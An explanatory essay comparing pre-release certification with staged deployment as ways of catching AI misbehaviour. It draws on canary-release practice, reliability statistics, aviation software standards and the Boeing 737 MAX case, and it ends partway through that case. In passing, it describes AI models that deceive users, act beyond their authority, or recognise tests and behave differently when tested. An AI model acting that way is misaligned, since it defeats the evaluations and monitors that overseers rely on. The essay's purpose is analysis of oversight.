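# Staged deployment and pre-release certification: which catches more AI misbehaviour

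## The two regimes and what it means to catch a failure

Pre-release certification and staged deployment are two ways of finding out whether a system misbehaves. Under pre-release certification, a regulator, an outside assessor or the developer examines evidence before anyone uses the system and decides whether it may be released. Under staged deployment, the developer releases the system to a small group first, watches what happens, and then widens the release or withdraws it. Aircraft makers depend mainly on certification, and the operators of large websites depend heavily on staged release. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use some of each. An AI system misbehaves when it does something its developer or user did not want, such as deceiving the user or acting beyond its authority. Which regime catches more misbehaviour matters most for models whose dangerous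 behaviour may appear only under real conditions.

Counting the failures that each regime has caught is a misleading way to compare them. A failure that an engineer removes before release leaves little public trace, while one that turns up in use brings complaints, news stories and sometimes an official inquiry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product starts with 100 faults, certification removes 90 and a trial with the first users removes 7. Outsiders may hear about those 7 and will probably hear about the last 3. All 10 will look like failures of certification, even though it removed most of the faults.

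Staged deployment has the same bias. A company that withdraws a faulty update after ten minutes on a few of its servers has no reason to announce it. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation company where Davidovich works, estimates that small trial releases prevent a quarter of all its incidents. Waze has to estimate the figure because nobody can count incidents that did not happen.

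The record for AI is even thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge how well current practices reduce risk, and noted that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Even outsiders with privileged access can publish only part of what they see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative. That assessment covered the pace of AI research, not failures, but a company can keep its near misses confidential in the same way.

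The two regimes also deal with different faults. Certification comes first, so the faults left for staged deployment are the ones that testers find hard to see. It is fairer to take one kind of failure at a time and compare whether each regime could have found it.

### Pre-release certification

*Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (Rushby, 2006) defines certification as a judgment that a system is adequately safe for a given application in a given environment. Aviation has a detailed procedure for certification, and *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the agency's version.

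The FAA first establishes a "certification basis", the set of rules that a particular design must meet. It can add "special conditions" for an unusual feature, which are extra rules for the design and not limits on its later use. The manufacturer then plans which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA judges in advance whether that evidence would be sound. Next, the manufacturer produces engineering data and safety assessments, runs ground and flight tests, and corrects whatever falls short. Finally, a board verifies that the design has met every requirement, and the FAA issues a type certificate. A separate certificate covers the factory.

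An approval of this kind covers one design, only in the uses and surroundings for which the applicant showed it to be safe. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how strictly aviation applies this limit to the software tools that engineers use during certification. If a tool changes, someone must qualify it again, at least in part, and if only its surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more active role for regulators, who could demand more tests, more safeguards around the model or further training before authorising a release if they find the evidence too weak.

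Tests make up only part of the evidence. Zietsman lists five categories in DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software: reviews, analyses, tests, traceability data and evidence about the development process. Every requirement must be traceable to code and to a test, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. According to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the previous version, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. People outside the development team have to carry out some of these objectives. All these checks can expose a fault that never occurs in any test.

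### Why a frontier model has no complete specification

Certification depends on its first step, the requirements, and frontier models are weakest there. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) defines frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and are mainly very large neural networks. Bengio and colleagues explain that such a model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions, with training adjusting the strengths of the connections inside the network until its output improves. Nobody writes the lines of code that an assessor would trace back to a requirement. Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework for AI documents, bases this point on the aviation community's work on machine learning, which found that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical.

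Developers write documents, often called a "model spec" or "constitution", on how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in these documents by generating more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models answered the requests, and their behaviour diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Three AI judges then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. They judged that all five answers violated the spec in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed little, though any two judges agreed only about 70%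 of the time. On closer reading, the researchers also found principles in the spec that contradict one another.

Zhang and colleagues built their requests to force conflicts, so these percentages don't indicate how often ordinary users run into one. They do show that a developer's written requirements can leave open whether a given answer is a failure. Safety requirements for learning software in physical systems are also scattered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) locates them in regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken human expectations.

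### Staged deployment

Staged deployment can work with less of a specification because it can compare the new version with the old one. Its best-documented form is the canary release, which Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it.

A small share of the traffic goes to the new version, the "canary", while the rest stays on the old version, the "control". Monitoring software compares the two on chosen metrics, such as response time and the proportion of requests that fail. A stopping rule sets the largest acceptable gap between them. If the gap exceeds that limit, the operators pause the release and restore the earlier version (a "rollback"). If the two versions perform similarly, the operators send more traffic to the new one. Google illustrates the benefit with an update that causes 20% of requests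 to fail. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by one percentage point.

The trial has to resemble the full release, or a clean result means little. If a service's users ask for many different things, a handful of requests will not represent them, and a trial at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear under heavy load. Choosing metrics is harder. Google advises using perhaps a dozen at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. The limits set on these metrics raise false alarms if they are too strict and let a bad release pass if they are too loose. The trial therefore still depends on requirements, because an automatic comparison can stop a release only over something that somebody thought to measure.

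That is a serious restriction for AI models. A website's server returns an error code when a request fails, but nothing marks a model's answer as false or manipulative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists what developers can monitor instead: data on how customers build the model into products and use it, usage data from those products, and reports of incidents and harm.

Most real systems pass through both regimes. Google expects ordinary testing to have given reasonable confidence in a release before any canary begins. Rushby attributes part of aviation's safety record to investigators who study accidents and incidents after certification and feed the lessons into later standards. For AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with the replay of known failures, simulation and tests in a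 closed environment. The agent then runs in "shadow mode", where it sees real work but can't change anything, before a canary release with fast rollback and continuous monitoring. In practice, however, AI assurance consists almost entirely of checkpoints before release, with little means of observing systems in use, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026).

### The three steps of catching a failure

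A failure counts as caught when someone notices it, traces it to its cause and stops it before serious harm. That takes three steps: the failure has to show itself, someone has to notice, and someone has to act in time. The chance of catching it is the product of the three:

P(caught) = P(shows itself) × P(noticed, if it shows) × P(stopped in time, if noticed)

Suppose a failure has a 90% chance of appearing during a trial, the monitors detect half of such failures, and the staff stop 80% of those the monitors report. The chance of catching the failure is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. Doubling the number of trial users would hardly help, because the failure is already likely to appear. Perfect monitoring would double the chance of catching it to 72%.

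The first factor depends on exposure, the amount of use in which the failure could have appeared, measured in hours, flights or conversations. Certification can partly avoid this dependence, because a reviewer can find a fault on paper without running anything. But its tests rely on guesses about what users will do, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives this limit as a reason to keep evaluating after release. Staged deployment gets its exposure from real use.

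Monitor sensitivity, the share of failures that monitoring detects when they occur, determines the second factor. Testers can miss failures too. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, reports nothing, because such teams often miss faults.

Acting in time should be easier before release, when no user is yet in danger, but whoever makes the decision must still be willing to refuse release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes competition that pushes AI companies to release quickly, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way to validate a developer's own decision to accept a risk. After release, even a prompt rollback helps only if the harm has not already happened.

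### Seven classes of failure

A failure class groups failures by the feature that determines how they can be found. Seven classes cover the cases from aviation, medicine, cloud services and AI.

- Frequent failures occur so often that even a short trial will include some. If a kettle's lid falls off on every tenth pour, its owner knows within days.
- Rare failures will probably not occur before the trial ends. A lift that sticks between floors once in ten years runs perfectly during the installer's visit. The rarer the failure, the more exposure it takes to see one.
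- Delayed failures have their cause in place from the start and their effect much later. Paint can look flawless for two winters and peel in the third. Painting more walls on the same day does not bring the answer forward.
- In a wrong-requirement failure, the system does what someone specified or measured, and that was a mistake. A call centre that rewards short calls will get them, including from staff who hang up on people with difficult problems. Rushby attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements. His example is a program that pumps fuel between an aircraft's tanks exactly as its requirements dictate. It is correct, but it is safe only if those requirements also keep the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied.
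- Shifted conditions cause failures when a system meets circumstances unlike those of its training or testing, a difference that engineers call distribution shift. Summer tyres that grip well on a dry test track slide on ice. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, as a case of unintended uses that emerged only after release.
- Some behaviour changes when the system recognises a test. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and then accelerate are the everyday version, and Volkswagen's diesel cars are the notorious one: their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that detection in. An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.
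- Irreversible failures do harm at their first occurrence that nobody can undo. A program that deletes the only copy of a family's photographs is one example, since rollback restores the program and not the pictures. Sometimes the release itself is irreversible. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them.

The classes overlap. A fault that is rare in the laboratory can become frequent once conditions shift. The Volkswagen software detected when it was being tested, but the regulators' requirement was also at fault, because it covered emissions in a laboratory when the aim was clean air on the road. The program that deletes photographs may do so once in a million runs, which makes the failure rare as well as irreversible. A longer trial would then raise the chance of seeing the failure, but someone would lose their photographs when it occurred.

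## How rarely a failure can occur and still be found

Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why such a strict target is reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems. But no trial of a practical length can show that a system meets the target.

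### The detection formula and the rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each trial, where a trial may be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a conversation with a chatbot. A single trial passes without the failure with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

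P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures in the trial. A trial long enough for np to equal 1 has a 63% chance of showing at least one failure, and a trial three times as long has a 95% chance.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to put an upper bound on the failure rate p after n trials without a failure. The true rate could be zero, or it could be too small to detect in n trials. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three". After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000.

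By this rule, a system must run for 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that it meets the aviation target. One aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take more than 340 years.

### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether better statistics could get round this arithmetic. They took a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that a test programme can rarely afford more than ten. A single failure is also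 too little data for a sound estimate.

One possible short cut is to fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to under 0.08% over six bug removals. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

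Redundancy looks more promising, but it depends on failures being independent. Several teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. For a very reliable system, testing can't establish whether simultaneous failures are rare enough. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no such failure, even though that rate is 100 times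 the aviation limit.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that run rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten inputs a second or more, so the exception doesn't help aviation. The exception fits chatbots better, because a developer can run many conversations in parallel, faster than any user types. But the tester must also decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. Checking a million transcripts for subtle deception would probably cost much more than producing them.

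### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini came at the problem from the other side and calculated how much a run without failures should reassure anyone. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a "prior" belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who knows nothing, they chose a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of going at least another t hours is:

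R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million hours is about one in a thousand. For even odds of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that real observers know more than they had assumed, so they calculated how strong an observer's prior belief must be. In one of their examples, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer who believes after the test that the system has that chance must have put it at 46% beforehand, so the test added four percentage points.

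A good development method might justify such a belief, but a track record builds confidence slowly. If a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is still one in twelve. Even this holds only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure resemblance.

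A clean record is weaker evidence still if the software or its surroundings change. A fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts only tests of the same version towards a reliability claim. This is awkward for AI developers, who keep updating their models. For a change in surroundings, Peter Ladkin gives the example of the date change in 2000, in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2020) quotes in *What do we know about software reliability?* Tests run under 1999 dates were no evidence about behaviour in 2000. Ladkin proposed testing on both sides of the change, which works only for changes that somebody foresees.

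Regulators have accepted this gap for decades. The billion-hour target, as Littlewood and Strigini cite it, excludes software faults, and the aviation guidelines they quote set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Certifiers instead rely on the quality of the development work, as the next section describes for flight software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends statistical testing but accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini objected to the exclusion of software faults, arguing that if a risk analysis requires no more than one failure in a billion hours, the limit has to cover design faults as well.

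They preferred to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### How common very rare faults are

This matters because software contains many very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini report that in E. N. Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

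A tester with one machine will almost certainly never see such a fault, but 10,000 customers running the program continuously will see it about twice a year between them. This is the simplest statistical argument for monitoring systems after release, since customers together run the program for more hours than any laboratory can.

The frequent faults cause most of the failures, however. Linger (1993) notes in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that Adams's failure rates span some four orders of magnitude, and cites an analysis in which under 3% of errors caused nearly two-thirds of reported failures. Testing that imitates real use tends to find these faults first, and then reliability improves more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini show this in data from a command and control system, where total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th,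 while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Adams's data are old, and Jones calls the data set tiny, but he values it as one of the few public sets that record how much customers used the software. IBM knew this because it charged by machine use. Most later data sets list faults without recording usage, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

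That calculation assumes a perfect record. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. The fleet would have to drive that far because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed, and a 20% margin requires about 96.

The results for injuries were much more encouraging. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate. Road tests before release can therefore establish a good deal about injuries but almost nothing about deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepted that accurate measurement of the cars' safety might be impossible until very many of them were on the road. *CUBICS* (2026), which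 proposes a method for assessing the machine-learning parts of such vehicles, still treats proof by mileage alone as impractical for rare catastrophes.

### A failure in one conversation out of 10 million

Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10 million. Before release, its developer tests it in a million conversations that resemble real use. The chance that the failure appears is 9.5%, so the model will probably pass. The developer then releases it to a limited group of users who hold 30 million conversations, and the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%.

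A failure that occurs may still go unnoticed. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and monitoring detects 30% of occurrences, the developer sees it on average three times in 100 million conversations. The release stage must then cover about 100 million conversations to give a 95% chance of noticing the failure at least once.

| Conversations | Chance that the failure occurs | Chance that monitoring notices it |
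|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3% |
| 10 million | 63% | 26% |
| 30 million | 95% | 59% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

Deployment reveals a failure only after it has affected someone. If a monitor has a 30% chance of noticing each occurrence, a failure will happen an average of 1/0.3, or 3.3, times by the time it is first noticed. A smaller release does not reduce that number, because it makes failures less frequent without changing the share that the monitor notices. It does limit the harm between the alarm and the rollback, while staff investigate. This benefit is large when a fault affects 20% of requests, as in Google's example of a bad update, and negligible when a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations.

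Finding a failure after an average of 3.3 occurrences is acceptable if the failure is an insulting reply or a wrong train time. If the failure is an agent wiping a hospital's records, two or three hospitals on average lose their records undetected, and the detected failure adds another. Even perfect monitoring would only reduce the average total to one. For catastrophic failures, staged deployment works only if monitors can recognise something less harmful that tends to happen first, such as an attempt that a safeguard blocked. *CUBICS* lists such near misses among the evidence that safety assessors can use.

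The example is also optimistic in two ways. First, it gives the monitor a separate 30% chance of catching each failure. A monitor might instead detect three types of failure out of ten and always miss the other seven, however many conversations it checked. Second, the formula assumes that failures occur independently, but a prompt that spreads on social media could cause many at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can change the probability of the next. If the dangerous conversations came in bursts of ten, with the same overall rate, the developer would need 300 million conversations instead of 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing a burst.

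### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

The detection formula applies to random sampling, but testers can choose which conversations to sample. Suppose the model in the example behaves dangerously only when it has administrator access to a computer network. It has that access in one conversation in 10,000, and it fails in one in 1,000 of those. A tester who samples only conversations with administrator access needs about 3,000 of them, rather than 30 million random conversations, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

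Linger recommends software tests that follow the expected pattern of use, and cites a finding that they are more than 20 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as tests designed to exercise every part of the code. But he recommends a separate round of tests for rarely used functions that must not fail, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

The gain depends on knowing which conversations are risky. Even 3,000 clean tests on those conversations put no limit on how often the failure occurs in conversations that nobody thought risky. A red team may find a failure that random sampling would miss, but its artificial conversations have no known frequency in real use, so a clean result gives no upper bound on the failure rate. Developers can partly address these problems by replaying real conversations through an unreleased model or by forecasting rare outputs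 statistically, as a later section explains. All these approaches assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

### Proof and design analysis

A proof covers cases that no tester has tried. In Cleanroom engineering, which Linger describes, developers state what each small part of a program should do, and the team uses reasoning to check that it does exactly that. Linger's sample procedure takes 15 such checks, although almost any real program has an essentially unlimited number of paths. Testing found an average of 3.3 errors per 1,000 lines in Cleanroom projects totalling more than half a million lines, whereas conventional software typically has 30 to 50 when testing begins. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, and Linger worked at the IBM centre that promoted the method.

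Littlewood and Strigini raise two objections to relying on proof. The first is that people and programs make mistakes in proofs, although better techniques should reduce that risk. The second, more serious objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none that yet qualified. Proving that a frontier model is safe is harder still, because there is no complete specification to check it against.

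### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from design reviews, earlier systems and proofs can still shorten a test if it justifies a stronger prior belief. But an assessor who is free to choose a prior can choose one that makes the system look better than it is. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) guards against this. Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed it for safety-critical software.

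An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors hold beliefs that detailed. Under CBI, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this value". CBI then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic conclusion among all those consistent with the statement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the aim as capturing all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing more.

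Applied to the AI example, with invented beliefs, it works as follows. The developer wants 95% confidence that the dangerous behaviour occurs in at most one conversation out of 10 million. Earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100 million. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90% exactly at one in 100 million. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10 million, where the model breaks the requirement but is hardest to expose. After n clean conversations, confidence in the requirement is:

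C = 0.9(1 − ε)^n / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − p)^n]

Here ε is one in 100 million and p is one in 10 million. Confidence reaches 95% after 8.3 million conversations, compared with 30 million under the rule of three, though the two percentages do not mean quite the same thing. If the earlier evidence justifies only 50% confidence, the developer needs about 33 million conversations, so using the prior does not reduce the number required.

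*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports the same pattern for driverless cars, where CBI could reduce the necessary test mileage to a feasible level if confidence is fairly high at the outset. The aviation target remains impractical even with CBI. An equally strong initial belief, 90% confidence in a rate ten times better than the limit, reduces the required failure-free hours from 3 billion to 830 million, or about 95,000 years for one aircraft. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies CBI to driverless cars, also warns that relying on failure-free operation alone can require an infeasible amount of testing, and proposes using other forms of verification to supply the remaining evidence.

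Developers can also use CBI to pace a staged release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". Before each stage, the developer calculates a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the system will run for a limited period without failing. Each stage without a failure raises the estimate, which permits a wider release.

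A simplified case shows how much the prior matters. Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that a model is incapable of a certain failure, but knows nothing about how often it would fail otherwise. After one clean stage, the chance that a second stage of equal size will also be clean is at least 97%, whatever the failure rate would be if the model can fail. For Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, the chance was 50%. The remaining risk of up to 3% is acceptable for a nuisance but much too high for a catastrophe. The developer can lower it before the next stage only by finding stronger evidence that the model cannot fail in that way, or by running more conversations at the current size, any of which could produce the catastrophe.

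## Certified flight software: the Boeing 737 MAX and two Airbus cases

No practical test can show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators judge it mainly by how its developers wrote and checked it. Developers usually follow the DO-178C guidelines. An applicant may propose another method, but must show that it achieves the same aims.

### How DO-178C matches checks to danger

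The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers first do a hazard analysis, listing the ways each aircraft function could stop or go wrong and rating the worst result. That rating determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Objectives checked independently | Code that tests must exercise |
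|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries, or a crew that may not cope | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: a heavier workload, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

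Developers trace every requirement to code and tests, so a reviewer can quickly see whether anyone has tested a given rule, such as that the autopilot must disengage when a pilot pushes the control column hard.

An independent check is done by someone other than the author, who may still work for the same company. Much of the regulator's oversight also happens inside the company. Rushby describes engineers who work for the manufacturers but oversee compliance on the FAA's behalf, with its approval. They may know a system better than an outsider could, and the FAA could not supply as many inspectors itself. But they have an obvious conflict of interest, which mattered in the case of the 737 MAX.

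### The strictest coverage test

Level A software must satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program chooses between two outcomes, and its conditions are the yes-or-no facts on which the choice depends. To satisfy MC/DC, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, 2001).

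In an invented example, reverse thrust may deploy if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a backup switch is on. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Switch on | Should reverse thrust deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
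| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the switch. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

For Level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because they produce both outcomes of the decision. But a program that read the switch backwards, treating "off" as "on", would pass both tests and fail test 3.

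MC/DC can still miss errors. If a misplaced bracket lets the switch alone deploy reverse thrust in the air, the program still passes all four tests with full coverage. If the rule itself is dangerous, a program that follows it will pass every test that engineers derive from it.

Rushby points out two less obvious benefits. Testers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so the requirements have to be almost as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test can reach, and experience has shown that such code may run after all. But Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers said the requirement was difficult to meet and the cost exorbitant.

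### The safety record of certified software

In 2011 Rushby observed that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) refine this claim by distinguishing verification, which checks software against its requirements, from requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. By their account, all accidents to modern aircraft have come from failures of requirements validation and none from failures of verification.

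The Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw in September 1993 shows the difference. The aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. To prevent deployment in the air, a requirement allowed the spoilers and reverse thrust only when the struts of both main wheels registered the aircraft's weight. The aircraft touched down on one side first, on a wet runway, so the software followed the requirement and delayed both, which lost braking time.

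The record is impressive, but it does not show how much of the credit belongs to the guidelines. Rushby approaches that question with a simple inequality:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software has a dangerous flaw) × P(it fails, if it has one)

Certifiers in effect assume that flawed software will fail, so the guidelines would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that they do, because several incidents short of a crash suggest a failure rate of about one in 10 million hours, or worse. He thinks it plausible that extensive testing of complete aircraft keeps the chance that flawed software fails below one in a thousand. In that case, the guidelines may reduce the chance of a flaw only to about one in 10,000. He also credits the manufacturers' long experience and the slow pace of change in aircraft design, neither of which a new industry can copy from a standard.

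### What MCAS did

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the aircraft's problems to its engines. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more efficient Airbus aircraft and decided to modify the 737 instead of designing a new plane. The new engines were too large to fit under the wings of the 1967 design, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. As a result, the aircraft's nose tended to rise in some steep manoeuvres, and the pilot's control column felt slacker than the regulations allow.

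Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It monitored the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally. A pilot could counter it with switches on the control column, but after a five-second pause MCAS would push again.

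The original design of MCAS was less dangerous because it worked only at high speed and needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a strong turning force. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to correct a handling problem found in test flights, and dropped the force requirement. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, Boeing also let MCAS move it up to 2.5 degrees per activation, instead of 0.6. Two activations could bring the stabiliser close to its limit. The documentation Boeing had submitted to the FAA still gave the lower figure, according to MSDN Magazine. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not.

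### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Regulations forbid any design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe, so the lower rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

The 737 MAX's certification rested on an assumption that pilots would recognise an unintended stabiliser movement and correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested it by making the stabiliser move in a simulator, without simulating the broken sensor that would cause the movement. A broken sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots in Boeing's tests therefore had one clear problem to deal with, without the several confusing alarms that pilots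 faced at once in the accidents.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption by November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing repeatedly cited the result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

Commercial pressure also affected what the reviewers saw. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the new one without simulator training. In 2013 a group of its employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact", and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed. In 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

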